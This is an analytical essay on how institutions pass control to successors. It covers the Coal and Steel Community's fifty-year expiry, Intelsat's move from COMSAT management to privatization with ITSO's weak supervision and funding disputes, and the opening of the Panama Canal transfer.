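The fifty-year term did not lead governments to create the Coal and Steel Community's successor. The Economic Community grew out of the failure of the defence plan in the 1950s, and the 1967 merger combined three overlapping executives. Governments would have had the same reasons for both steps if the Paris Treaty had been permanent. When the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, lowered the Coal and Steel Community's flag in Brussels on 23 July 2002, Banks (2002) remarked in European Voice that not many people may have noticed. On this evidence, the treaty's expiry under Article 97 mostly formalised a handover that had happened long before.

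Euratom's history suggests that the Coal and Steel Community might not have ended in 2002 without Article 97, which set its treaty's fifty-year term. Euratom had the same founding members and went through the same merger of institutions in 1967, but its treaty has no end date, and it still exists as a separate legal entity. The comparison is imperfect, since nuclear power raises safety and weapons questions that coal does not, and governments might have kept Euratom even if its treaty had had an end date. Still, it shows that merging the institutions did not by itself end the old treaties. In 1991 Britain wanted to abolish the Coal and Steel Community but did not expect to get the necessary unanimity. Without Article 97, any one government could have kept the treaty in force indefinitely.

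The fifty-year limit also meant that anyone who wanted the Commission to keep its special powers had to make the case for them. Leigh warned that the Commission might try to keep its right to make rules for coal and steel without the Council, but after 2002 it would have needed new law to do so. Whether losing these powers was a gain depends on what one wants from an executive. Leigh saw rule-making by the Council as negotiation with the member states, while Pescatore thought the weak executive created in 1957 was the chief cause of the later Community's troubles. The general treaty probably provided better accountability by 2002, because voters elected the Parliament directly and it shared in making laws, whereas the old Assembly had to win its influence by complaining.

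Finally, because the expiry date was known, officials dealt with details they might otherwise have left alone. Bower (2002), in *European Coal and Steel Community Treaty Expires, July 2002*, notes that in June 2002 ministers approved new rules on state aid to coal and a regulation that kept steel companies reporting their statistics until the end of the year. Trade policy was a larger matter. Member states had kept their own powers over trade in coal and steel even after the merger, and Pescatore expected these powers to pass to the European Community at expiry. If they did, the last real transfer of power in 2002 was from the governments to the Community.

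### An expiry without a successor

Without the Treaty of Rome, the ban on tariffs, quotas and discrimination in coal and steel would have lapsed on 24 July 2002, and each government could have imposed them again. The court would have lost its jurisdiction over the industries, and companies could have taken complaints only to their national courts. The reserves would have reverted to the member states, who would also have had to agree on who was responsible for the outstanding loans. Control would have returned to national governments by default. The old Ruhr controls would not have revived, because the Allies had ended them in 1953, so Germany would have had sole control of the Ruhr, which France had set out to prevent.

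Any government content with that default could also have demanded concessions for agreeing to a new treaty, and its bargaining position would have grown stronger each year as the date approached.

The fifty-year term protected the founders from this. A five-year term would have ended in July 1957, four months after the six governments signed the Treaty of Rome and more than five months before it took effect. The governments would have needed an emergency extension, and the French parliament, which had blocked the Defence Community in 1954, would have been among those able to refuse it.

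## Intelsat: from an American manager to member governments to shareholders, 1964 to 2005

Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its founders expected to replace their interim agreement of 1964 within about five years but, unlike the founders of the Coal and Steel Community, they set no expiry date. The agreement was to stay in force until lasting terms replaced it.

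During the 1970s, control of Intelsat passed from an American company to the member countries as a group. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a company, which private investors bought four years later. The United States gave up its majority in the first handover but still dictated many of the terms of the second.

### Why the United States promised to renegotiate

In the early 1960s only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the country, told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build its own global satellite system. According to Forethought, the government preferred a system that would reach developing countries before they drifted towards the Soviet Union. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. Its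 system would probably have served the busy routes to Europe and little else. Geostationary satellites suited the government's aim better because they stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, through an act of 1962. Telephone carriers got half the shares and the public got the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) dates its formation to 1 February 1963 and describes its task as setting up a global system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable".

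That haste shaped the negotiations. In February 1964 American officials met European governments in Rome. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) lists getting a system into operation as soon as possible as the first objective. COMSAT planned to launch a first satellite over the North Atlantic in 1965 and to choose the design of the worldwide system that September. Foreign partners were welcome if they did not delay this schedule. The officials thought American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the country had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the later organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the early one. They also admitted that their own thinking about the later organisation had not got very far.

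European telephone administrations could have leased channels from COMSAT instead of investing in the system. The State Department thought leasing would be easier to negotiate and better for keeping management in American hands. But European interest in investing revived once Britain indicated that it might put in money, and the Americans thought the system needed some European participation to cover its costs.

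COMSAT still hoped to deal with governments one at a time. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, reported in March 1964 that this might not be possible (*Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*). The Europeans had written that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and a British official claimed that his government and the French agreed on every point.

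The Americans kept the Soviet Union at a distance, and it did not join. When Moscow agreed to talks early in 1964, Chayes advised waiting until June, by which time the European negotiations should have advanced far enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal", according to the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. At the meeting that followed, which Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Soviet delegates questioned an American majority based on telephone traffic and called it discriminatory that the founders could set the terms for countries joining after the first six months. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

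Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans wanted to settle the permanent terms later, when their position would be stronger, and the United States wanted control while the hardest choices to reverse were still open. The main such choice was the type of satellite, because it would determine which countries could afford a ground station. Forethought adds a commercial reason to hurry, since new transatlantic cables planned for 1966 might have taken much of the traffic.

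### What 61 per cent of the votes could do

The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the main text, and each then signed a second, commercial agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to do so. Whoever signed the second agreement was the country's *signatory*, which invested the money and cast the votes. Signatories owned the satellites in proportion to their investment, and each had as many votes on the governing committee as its percentage quota. The American signatory was COMSAT, a company that the agreement also named as manager. COMSAT ran the system, held most of the votes on the committee that supervised it, and answered to its own shareholders.

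Accounts differ on how large its majority was. Forethought gives 60.1 per cent at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, but these two figures do not fit together. The annex to the treaty text in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) settles the matter. It lists COMSAT at 61.0 per cent, and the nineteen founding quotas add up to exactly 100. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, and existing quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. A founder could therefore lose no more than 17 per cent of its original quota in this way:

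- 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63
- 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.88

Only the higher figure preserves an American majority. The limit on newcomers was close to the highest that would preserve it, since a limit of 18 per cent would have left COMSAT with 50.02 per cent. The figure of 60.1 may be COMSAT's share slightly later, after the first few newcomers had joined.

Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win alone if members with another 8.5 points attended to make a quorum. On fourteen listed matters, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 points between them. These matters included budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the type of satellite and COMSAT's own fee as manager. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so COMSAT needed at least four more from Europe. The Europeans held 30.5 points and could block any of these decisions if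 they voted together.

But on some of the fourteen, the Europeans could only delay a decision. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra points to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply. The lower threshold applied to choosing the satellites for basic worldwide coverage, and to the budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the trial satellites of 1965. It did not apply to later generations of satellites. The drafters gave the United States the most freedom over the early choices, which it cared about most. These rules may have mattered mainly as a background threat, since Forethought finds that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

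The other members could inspect COMSAT's accounts and ask for any information they needed for their committee work. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge for Intelsat equipment, unless the inventions concerned rockets. COMSAT needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. But no combination of the other members could outvote COMSAT, and they could not replace it as manager without changing the treaty.

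### The definitive agreements of 1971

The promise to renegotiate was mostly about procedure. By 1 January 1969 the committee had to report on possible permanent arrangements, including whether to make the interim ones permanent. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties undertook to "seek to ensure" that the new terms would take effect by the start of 1970. Those terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, protect existing investments, and let all parties contribute to general policy. The agreement did not require the United States to give up its majority or COMSAT to stop acting as manager.

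In October 1967 the United States tabled its own proposals, which survive in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The committee reported on time, and the conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview in the COMSAT History archive that Intelsat had some 69 members by then, up from eighteen or nineteen founders. Agreement took two more years and two more conferences. According to Forethought, the breakthrough was a compromise that Japan and Australia proposed in 1970. Governments could sign the text from August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

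The United States lost nothing by the delay, since COMSAT kept its majority throughout. It could have stalled for longer, and its reasons for not doing so are harder to establish than its reasons for making the promise. By 1969 it already had a working geostationary network covering every inhabited continent, so the period when control was most valuable had passed. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and route calls through them, and it wanted Intelsat to win friends abroad. Breaking a written promise to nearly seventy governments would have endangered that cooperation and goodwill.

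The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) created an Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote, and a Meeting of Signatories, in which each signatory had one vote. A Board of Governors handled budgets, charges and contracts. It had roughly twenty members, plus up to five more for groups of small investors. Votes on the Board depended on how much each signatory used the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. The other governors shared any excess equally.

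Important decisions by the Board needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, COMSAT could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. It could no longer stop a proposal that almost everybody else supported, which it had been able to do under the interim agreement. Passing its own proposals also became harder, since it now needed 26.7 percentage points from at least three other governors.

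In the long run, the cap probably mattered less than tying votes to use. As traffic elsewhere grew, the American share kept falling without further negotiation. By July 2001 it was 21.8 per cent, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### How COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat

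COMSAT received a final management contract lasting six years from when the agreement took effect. At first it answered directly to the Board. A Secretary General handled Intelsat's legal and administrative affairs but had no authority over COMSAT, and could observe its major contract negotiations but not join them. By the end of 1976, a Director General would take charge of all management and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract.

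Meanwhile, the members had to decide what would replace it. The Board was to begin a study within a year, commission reports from at least three management consultancies in different parts of the world, and make recommendations within four years. The Assembly had until the end of the fifth year to choose a structure. This left a year between choosing the structure and having to rely on it, and about two years for the new chief executive to work alongside the old manager.

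COMSAT's management role ended in 1979, as planned. The contract had a fixed end date, and the preparations for it had their own deadlines. The interim agreement, by contrast, had expressed only a hope about when the new terms would begin, and the members missed that target by three years. Ending COMSAT's role was also easier than settling the new terms, because by then governments had already agreed that COMSAT would give up the role.

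COMSAT kept some influence after the handover. It remained the American signatory and the largest investor, and it could compete for technical work, which the Director General had to contract out wherever practicable. American industry had less to lose than the change in voting suggests. Under the old agreement, members' quotas helped decide where work should go when bids were equally good. Under the new one, Intelsat was to award work in such cases so as to encourage worldwide competition.

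### Why the members gave up the treaty organisation

Until the early 1980s Intelsat was the only wholesale supplier of some kinds of international satellite service. Its members had agreed to consult the Assembly before setting up separate international systems, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. American companies applied to compete in 1983, and President Reagan allowed them to in 1984. PanAmSat, the first commercial company to attempt a global satellite system, began launching satellites in 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year, and during the 1990s such cables took over telephone traffic between fixed points.

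The new operators complained that they could not compete fairly. Under the 1971 agreement, member states exempted Intelsat from national income tax, direct property tax and customs duties on its satellites. It also had immunity from legal liability. Governments routinely give such privileges to the organisations they create, so that no single member can control them through taxes or lawsuits. The privileges are harder to justify for a business that sells the same service as a taxpaying rival. PanAmSat and others stood to gain from this argument, but Intelsat's own managers also came to favour privatization, because the Assembly normally met only every two years and they found intergovernmental decisions too slow for the market.

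Richer members had another reason to lose interest. Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced Intelsat to lower prices on busy routes, it also had to lower them in developing countries, where Forethought argues they would otherwise have been much higher. This was useful foreign policy while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, but much less useful after the Cold War.

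In 1998 the members took a partial step toward privatization by moving five satellites to New Skies, a Dutch company that would compete with Intelsat. The following year Intelsat announced that it would become a private corporation itself.

### The ORBIT Act and the transfer of 2001

Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act, in March 2000. Intelsat had already announced that it would privatize, so the law cannot be the reason it did, but the law did affect how. It required Intelsat to become a for-profit corporation with a board largely independent of the former signatories, give up every privilege it had received from governments, and sell shares to the public.

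By this time COMSAT had little more than a fifth of the investment in Intelsat, too small a share to impose such conditions under any voting rules. Congress instead used access to the American market. The new company would need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to serve customers in the United States, and the Act required the FCC to consider whether Intelsat had met the conditions before granting the licences. Although the United States had lost its majority in 1973, it could still decide who sold satellite services on its territory.

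The United States made this demand unilaterally of an organisation with well over a hundred members, and the European Commission objected. In August 2000 it said that the Act might conflict with American obligations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and that the European Union would consider a complaint if Washington used the Act against European interests. No complaint followed. GAO's interviewees said this was because Intelsat had met the conditions, so the FCC did not have to refuse a foreign company a licence on grounds that might have broken trade rules.

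On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred virtually all its financial assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. Each signatory received shares in proportion to its investment. The company took on some public duties, and governments kept a small treaty organisation to oversee them. Two months earlier, the FCC had ruled that the plan met the Act's requirements, on condition that a public share offering followed. It concluded that most directors would have no connection with a signatory, and that the company would deal only at arm's length with businesses that had received Intelsat assets, which presumably included New Skies.

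Giving the shares to the signatories made the transfer simple, because nobody had to value the company or find a buyer. It also left ownership almost unchanged.

| Share of Intelsat, Ltd. (per cent) | July 2001 | May 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT, by then part of Lockheed Martin | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Other former signatories | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| All other owners | 13.9 | 23.4 |

By GAO's count, which includes COMSAT, former signatories held 86.1 per cent of Intelsat's shares in 2001 and 76.6 per cent in 2004. Outsiders had bought even less than this small fall suggests, because an Intelsat subsidiary held 3.8 per cent of the shares in 2004. Some of the former signatories were still state-controlled telephone companies, so their governments remained indirect part-owners of Intelsat.

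From that day, the Assembly no longer had authority over the business. Directors now had legal duties to the company under Bermudan law, and it could be taxed and sued like any other company. Competitors and courts gained some power over Intelsat, while member states lost most of theirs, especially small ones that had held few shares but had an equal vote in the Assembly.

### The share offering that never took place

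The Act's sponsors wanted a public offering because it would reduce the former signatories' stakes. Many former signatories were also large buyers of satellite capacity in their home countries, and rivals suspected they would favour a supplier they partly owned. Some of the companies and experts who spoke to GAO did not consider the privatization complete without the offering.

The first deadline was 1 October 2001, less than three months after the transfer. Congress and the FCC moved it three times. In December 2003 the FCC warned that if Intelsat missed the deadline it would restrict or refuse the company's applications and revoke its existing American licences. Intelsat filed to sell shares in March 2004. In May, Congress extended the deadline to 30 June 2005 and allowed the FCC to add another six months. Intelsat then withdrew its filing the same month.

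Weak markets for telecommunications shares probably caused some of the delay, but the penalty was also hard to use. Revoking the licences would have interrupted service to American customers to punish the company for a late share sale, so postponing the deadline was easier each time it approached.

On 16 August 2004 Intelsat announced that its board had agreed to sell the whole company to four private investors. The sale needed approval from regulators and from shareholders holding 60 per cent of the shares. It would remove the former signatories altogether, which a public offering would not have done, but it would give the public no chance to buy shares. In October 2004 Congress changed the law to accommodate the sale, allowing Intelsat to skip the offering if it could certify that the former signatories' stakes had shrunk substantially and no longer gave them effective control. The sale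 closed in January 2005. That July Congress also repealed the privatization criteria for companies split off from Intelsat, such as New Skies, and lifted some of the remaining restrictions on Intelsat and its successors.

The buyout achieved the offering's purpose if that was to stop telephone companies from favouring a supplier they owned, but not if it was to spread ownership. In under four years, Intelsat passed from the signatories of more than a hundred countries to four investment firms. The signatories kept the proceeds, although their stakes had begun as contributions to a public service.

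### Did the ORBIT Act open foreign markets?

Congress had justified the Act as a way to promote competition, and in 2004 some members asked GAO whether satellite companies now found it easier to sell abroad. Between February and June, GAO interviewed five satellite operators and six scholars and lawyers, whom it chose for their recent articles or speeches on competition in the industry. It also spoke to officials from relevant agencies and searched government records for complaints.

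All five operators and four of the experts said that access to markets outside the United States had generally improved, but few gave the ORBIT Act much credit. The five operators and four of the experts pointed to WTO agreements, particularly the commitments on basic telecommunications that took effect in 1998. Two operators and one expert mentioned the worldwide privatization of state telephone companies. Only one operator thought that the Act had helped, arguing that breaking the ownership link between Intelsat and national telephone companies had encouraged those companies to consider other suppliers.

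Some obstacles remained. Interviewees described countries that offered contracts to domestic satellite companies first, restricted foreign content, or were slow to issue licences. Several thought Intelsat still benefited from decades of familiarity and customers' investments in equipment designed for its satellites. Some companies wanted the FCC to investigate under a section of the Act that banned exclusive arrangements. The FCC replied that their allegations were too general, and even those who had raised the issue in licensing cases had never made a formal complaint.

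Eleven interviews show that few in the industry thought highly of the Act, but they cannot measure its effect. GAO did not compare prices or market shares before and after 2000. The companies interviewed also had a stake in the answers, since they included Intelsat and its competitors. However, the timing supports the sceptics. The WTO commitments and Intelsat's decision to privatize both came before the Act. The former signatories still owned most of the company when the interviews took place, so the change of ownership that the Act was supposed to bring about had barely begun.

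GAO also heard that Intelsat was the only satellite supplier in some countries because they had too little traffic to attract others. GAO did not interview telephone companies in those countries. Customers in those countries had relied on Intelsat's duty to charge everyone the same rates. More competition elsewhere did little for them, and they could not easily switch suppliers if the new owners raised prices.

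## The treaty bodies left to supervise Intelsat and Inmarsat

Intelsat's satellites and customer contracts passed to a private company in July 2001. Governments kept the treaty organisation that had owned them as a supervisor, with an office in Washington, but renamed it the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) and took away its power to run satellites. Its 149 member states meet in an Assembly, and a Director General does the daily work.

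ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists three duties for Intelsat: to maintain global coverage and connectivity, to serve "lifeline" customers (countries that depended on Intelsat for their links abroad), and to give everyone non-discriminatory access to its system. A treaty binds states, not companies, so ITSO and Intelsat put these duties into a contract, the Public Services Agreement. ITSO regards the company's promises as made in exchange for the satellites and orbital rights the company received.

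Intelsat's *Request for Commission Action* (2020) sets out the contract's definitions, which make the duties lighter than they sound. The company satisfies the coverage duty if it offers capacity on at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, so that any country can connect to any other. Non-discriminatory access means a "fair and equitable opportunity" to use the system. The lifeline duty was more specific because it came with contracts that protected prices. Four of ITSO's six supervisory tasks concerned those contracts and their customers, and the last of the contracts expired in 2019.

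It is unclear how much of the lifeline duty remains. In ITSO's *AP-41 Working Group 4th Report* (2025), the Director General said that the principle survives in the treaty but that members needed a shared definition of a lifeline country. The American delegate warned that drawing up a new list could become sensitive.

### The common heritage

A geostationary satellite needs a position above the equator and frequencies free of interference from other satellites. Governments register both with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Intelsat had built up a valuable collection of registrations over the decades, partly because its members let it take priority over their own national satellites. The members called this collection their "common heritage", and they placed it with the United States and the United Kingdom rather than giving it to the new company. As "notifying administrations",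 these two governments deal with the ITU and authorise the company to use the positions and frequencies. The United States has most of the registrations, and Intelsat's 2020 filing names 23 orbital positions under American licences.

A registration lasts only while somebody uses it. If a satellite fails or moves away, the government can suspend the registration for up to three years before the ITU cancels it. ITSO's *AP-41 Working Group 5th Report* (2025) shows why early notice matters. Governments that agree on a replacement operator six months into a suspension have two and a half years to complete the transfer, but only two months if they agree after two years and ten months. A government that files again after a cancellation joins the ITU's queue without priority. ITSO lost a significant part of its Ka-band frequencies in the decade after 2001, mainly because the ITU changed its procedures.

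An amendment to the treaty, in force since 16 January 2017, tries to preserve the public duties even if the original company disappears. According to ITSO's *About us*, it applies if the company stops using a frequency assignment, uses it in ways the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy. The United States or the United Kingdom may then authorise only an operator that has signed a public services agreement with ITSO, so the duties pass to the assignment's next user. When Intelsat went bankrupt in 2020, it reorganised its debts and kept operating under its existing agreement, so no replacement was necessary. ITSO's legal adviser expects to need the amendment if an operator is liquidated.

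The two notifying governments still have wide discretion. The American delegate told ITSO that his government's obligation might extend to licensing a replacement operator, but not to finding one. He also questioned why ITSO should try to keep unused spectrum when other governments could file for it under the ordinary ITU rules. He had a point, since a reserved slot provides no service without a satellite. ITSO is concerned that members could never recover a slot once they had lost it, and that its next user would have no obligations to them.

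African members proposed a different safeguard, with one notifying administration in each of ITSO's five regions. The legal adviser replied that reallocating existing slots would require another treaty amendment, because the United States and the United Kingdom keep them for as long as they belong to ITSO. Although the members own the common heritage in name, they cannot take away these two governments' right to keep the slots by an ordinary vote.

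American control has also given ITSO its firmest legal protection. ITSO (2006) warned the FCC that Intelsat might become insolvent, and asked it to attach conditions to the company's licences. In 2008 the FCC required Intelsat to remain a signatory to the Public Services Agreement and refused to recognise any successor that did not take on the same obligations. These conditions help keep the contract in place but do less to ensure that Intelsat carries it out, since a company can stop paying or reporting and still be a signatory. The United Kingdom imposed no similar conditions. Its regulator, Ofcom, handles the ITU filings but does not license satellites, according to its *Report to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (ITSO)* (2026).

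### A supervisor paid by the company it supervised

The company funds ITSO, and member states pay nothing towards it. For the first twelve years, the company paid under a mechanism that governments had fixed before the privatization. After that, the contract required only that ITSO's Director General and the company's chief executive negotiate the amount each year in good faith. They reached agreements for 2013 to 2016 and 2016 to 2019.

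Intelsat stopped paying ITSO in July 2019. ITSO drew on its reserves, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat upsets ITSO with non-payment*, and in November it took Intelsat to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce to obtain the funding and the network data it needed for its supervision. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, which suspended the case. The American Bankruptcy Institute puts the company's debts at about $16 billion.

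The sums in dispute with ITSO were tiny by comparison. Advanced Television's *ITSO to bite the dust?* (2020) reports that a 2013 agreement had capped the funding at $1.8 million a year, and that ITSO had asked for almost $2 million. Intelsat examined ITSO's accounts, alleged overspending, and pointed out that its revenue had been falling by around $100 million a year. It offered $50,000 a month until June 2021, a third of the capped rate. ITSO's request for more than the cap gave Intelsat grounds to dispute the amount, but it hardly justified paying nothing.

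Intelsat also wanted ITSO to close. The treaty has no end date, but since 2013 the Assembly has been able to terminate it by a two-thirds vote of the members present, without ratification. In November 2020 Intelsat expected such a vote the following summer, with the support of ITSO's own staff. Intelsat asked the FCC to prepare by writing the coverage and access duties directly into the company's licences.

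Intelsat argued that ITSO had always been a transitional body, that most of its tasks had ended with the lifeline contracts, and that competition now guaranteed access. It noted that 8 per cent of the world had internet access in 2001 and a narrow majority had it by 2018. Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States had been calling for ITSO's termination for nearly a decade. The case was weakest for the countries that the lifeline duty had protected, since by Intelsat's own figures just over 16 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet. Under Intelsat's plan, a government that thought the company had treated it unfairly would also have had to complain to an American regulator, in which it had no vote.

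The members kept ITSO. If all 149 voted, fifty could block a termination, and ITSO counts 45 members in Africa alone. But the organisation was weak. Short settlements during and after the bankruptcy paid for its operations intermittently. The Public Services Agreement still had no minimum payment, and in ITSO's *Contribution from the DG to WG Meeting 2* (2025) the Director General noted that the agreement lacked "any meaningful enforceability mechanisms", including penalties. The arbitration fund needed refilling, and the natural source of money was the company ITSO might have to take to arbitration. In its last deal with ITSO, on 3 July 2025, Intelsat agreed to pay $356,000 less than the budget the Assembly had approved and insisted on paying monthly, and ITSO had to postpone paying its staff.

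Intelsat had also stopped supplying much of the information that ITSO needed. The contract requires reports detailed enough to show that the company is meeting its duties, and in 2006 Intelsat agreed that they would cover its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. ITSO hoped to get some of the missing data from the notifying administrations. ITSO's *AP-41 Working Group 2nd Report* (2025) records the American delegate's reply that some of it could only come from the company.

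In its annual report of December 2025, ITSO concluded that it "was unable to assess" whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations that year. This does not mean that Intelsat had broken them. Anyone can check where its satellites are, and it very probably met the coverage duty. But a supervisor needs to see contracts and prices to find out whether a small country gets fair terms. ITSO was therefore least able to assess the duty to offer fair terms, which mattered most to customers with no other supplier.

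### The C-band payments

While Intelsat was disputing less than $2 million a year, it stood to receive one of the largest payments in the satellite industry's history. American regulators wanted part of the C-band, which satellites used to distribute television, for 5G mobile phones, and the FCC offered operators money to clear it quickly. Advanced Television's *SES vs Intelsat nears conclusion* gives totals of $4.865 billion for Intelsat and $3.968 billion for its rival SES. Intelsat's total would have funded ITSO, at $1.8 million a year, for about 2,700 years. Intelsat announced that it would receive nearly $3.7 billion of its total after it finished the work.

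ITSO's members appear to have had no claim on this money. The three duties entitle them to service but not to a share of the company's income. The members also had little connection with the cleared spectrum. The common heritage includes C-band frequencies, but none of the 23 positions on Intelsat's list lies above the longitudes of the mainland United States, so satellites outside the common heritage probably provided most of the American service.

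The fights over the payments were between private parties. Intelsat's creditors went to trial over which part of the group should receive the cash. SES sued for half of the combined total under an earlier agreement between the companies, and won an important appeal, as Advanced Television's *SES set to win Intelsat C-band claim* reports.

When SES later bought Intelsat, it promised the sellers, in addition to the price, rights to part of the proceeds if the combined company made money from giving up as much as 100 megahertz more of the C-band, according to the companies' announcement. The governments that transferred Intelsat's assets in 2001 could have asked for a similar right.

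### A new owner under the same contract

SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, completed its $3.1 billion purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025, six days after the FCC approved it. In *FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat*, Masambu (2025) told ITSO's members that the licence conditions would continue to apply. In October, ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) noted that the United Kingdom had not yet given a similar confirmation for its slots.

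Relations improved at once. SES made the monthly payments on time or early, and by the end of the year it had replaced Intelsat's last deal with one that runs to 30 June 2028, the end of ITSO's 2028 fiscal year. It also began talks about what information it would supply. The Public Services Agreement had not changed, so these improvements came from the new owner's attitude. In its annual report, ITSO welcomes a "historic" new era and spends several pages on SES's launches, partnerships and earnings. ITSO has good reason to be polite to SES, which had just rescued it from six years of financial trouble.

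ITSO's working group wanted firmer terms, including penalties, better information and a way to pay for future disputes. It acknowledged that formal amendment would be difficult and suggested multi-year funding and cooperation agreements as substitutes. These agreements can help while they last, but the company can decline to renew them.

In 2026 ITSO worked on protecting the contract from another bankruptcy. American law allows a bankrupt company to reject an "executory" contract, roughly one in which both sides still have duties to perform and a serious failure by one would release the other. ITSO (2026) argues that the Public Services Agreement is not executory, because no breach by Intelsat or SES would free ITSO from its responsibilities. This argument may well persuade a court, but it also reveals ITSO's main weakness, which is that it cannot respond to a breach by withholding its own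 performance.

ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) for the Assembly of 30 September to 2 October 2026 included possible revisions to the agreement with SES and a template for agreements with other operators. A later *Tentative Working Agenda* added a report on how well SES had performed its public duties.

### Why Inmarsat's supervisor had more leverage

Inmarsat began as a treaty organisation that provided satellite communications to ships. It became a company in 1999, two years before Intelsat, and its members also left a treaty body to supervise it, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO). IMSO's central task is to make sure ships in distress can call for help by satellite. It received a special share in the company that let it block changes to the articles protecting this service.

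Governments later extended IMSO's oversight beyond Inmarsat to any satellite operator that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, approves for distress services. Iridium, an American company, started providing these services in 2020. Viasat, another American company, bought Inmarsat in 2023 and took over its distress obligations.

The operators pay for IMSO's supervision, just as Intelsat was supposed to pay for ITSO's. According to ITSO's *AP-41 Working Group 3rd Report* (2025), ITSO's officials asked about the arrangements at IMSO and at Eutelsat IGO, a similar body that supervises the privatized European operator Eutelsat. They learned that both bodies' agreements set a maximum payment but no minimum, and that the operators had always paid. ITSO's Deputy Director General saw the lack of a guaranteed minimum as a vulnerability in ITSO's agreement. It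 probably was one, but it cannot explain why Intelsat, unlike the other operators, did not always pay, because the other two agreements had no guaranteed minimum either.

A better explanation is that operators need permission to sell the service IMSO supervises. International safety rules require most large ships to carry approved distress equipment. An operator needs official approval to sell distress services to those ships, and has to accept IMSO's oversight to keep that approval. Intelsat already had its satellites when it stopped paying ITSO, and it got its licences from national regulators, so ITSO could not take away the satellites or the licences.

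The duty IMSO supervises is also easier to check. Engineers can measure how often a distress channel is available, and if one fails, crews and rescue services will notice. If a poor country pays too much for satellite capacity, that may go unnoticed outside the company. IMSO supervises more than one operator, so it depends less on any single one for its income.

Eutelsat IGO complicates this account, because it has no distress service to certify, yet its operator paid too. Unlike ITSO, it does have an observer's seat on the company's board, so it learns of decisions early instead of waiting for reports.

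Intelsat's finances may also have mattered, although it stopped paying ITSO ten months before it filed for bankruptcy, and the payments were trivial compared with its debts. SES, which had debts of about €6 billion in September 2025, has paid under the same contract. Intelsat was able to refuse because ITSO lacked leverage, but refusing was still the company's choice, and a later owner could make the same choice when the funding agreement ends in 2028.

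## The Panama Canal: a twenty-year transfer and its aftermath

When the United States handed the Panama Canal to Panama, it kept a treaty right that allows it to use military force to reopen the canal. This is a much stronger power than the members of Intelsat kept, which was a small office to watch the company that took over their satellites. The canal transfer lasted from 1 October 1979 to noon on 31 December 1999, more than three times as long as COMSAT took to withdraw from managing Intelsat.

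The United States had built the canal and controlled the Canal Zone, a strip of land about ten miles wide around it, under a treaty signed within weeks of Panama's independence in 1903. The Zone had American police, courts, schools and shops. Panamanian governments tried to renegotiate the treaty almost from the start. In January 1964 a quarrel over flying Panama's flag in the Zone led to riots in which more than twenty Panamanians died, most of them from American gunfire. Panama broke off diplomatic relations and restored them only when the United States agreed to talk.

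The talks took thirteen years. By 1977 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a transfer, partly because soldiers would find it hard to guard locks and dams against sabotage in a hostile country.

### Two treaties with different lifespans

President Jimmy Carter and General Omar Torrijos, Panama's military ruler, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. The text of both, with the US Senate's changes, is in *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*. The first, the Panama Canal Treaty, let the United States run the canal until noon, Panama time, on 31 December 1999. Under the new terms, Panama, "as territorial sovereign", granted the United States the right to operate the canal, so from 1979 the Americans ran it with Panama's permission. When the treaty expired, Panama would receive the canal in working order and free of debt, and would pay nothing for the land, buildings and equipment.

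This was a sunset clause on the old holder's rights. Like the Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year term, it needed no further decision to take effect.

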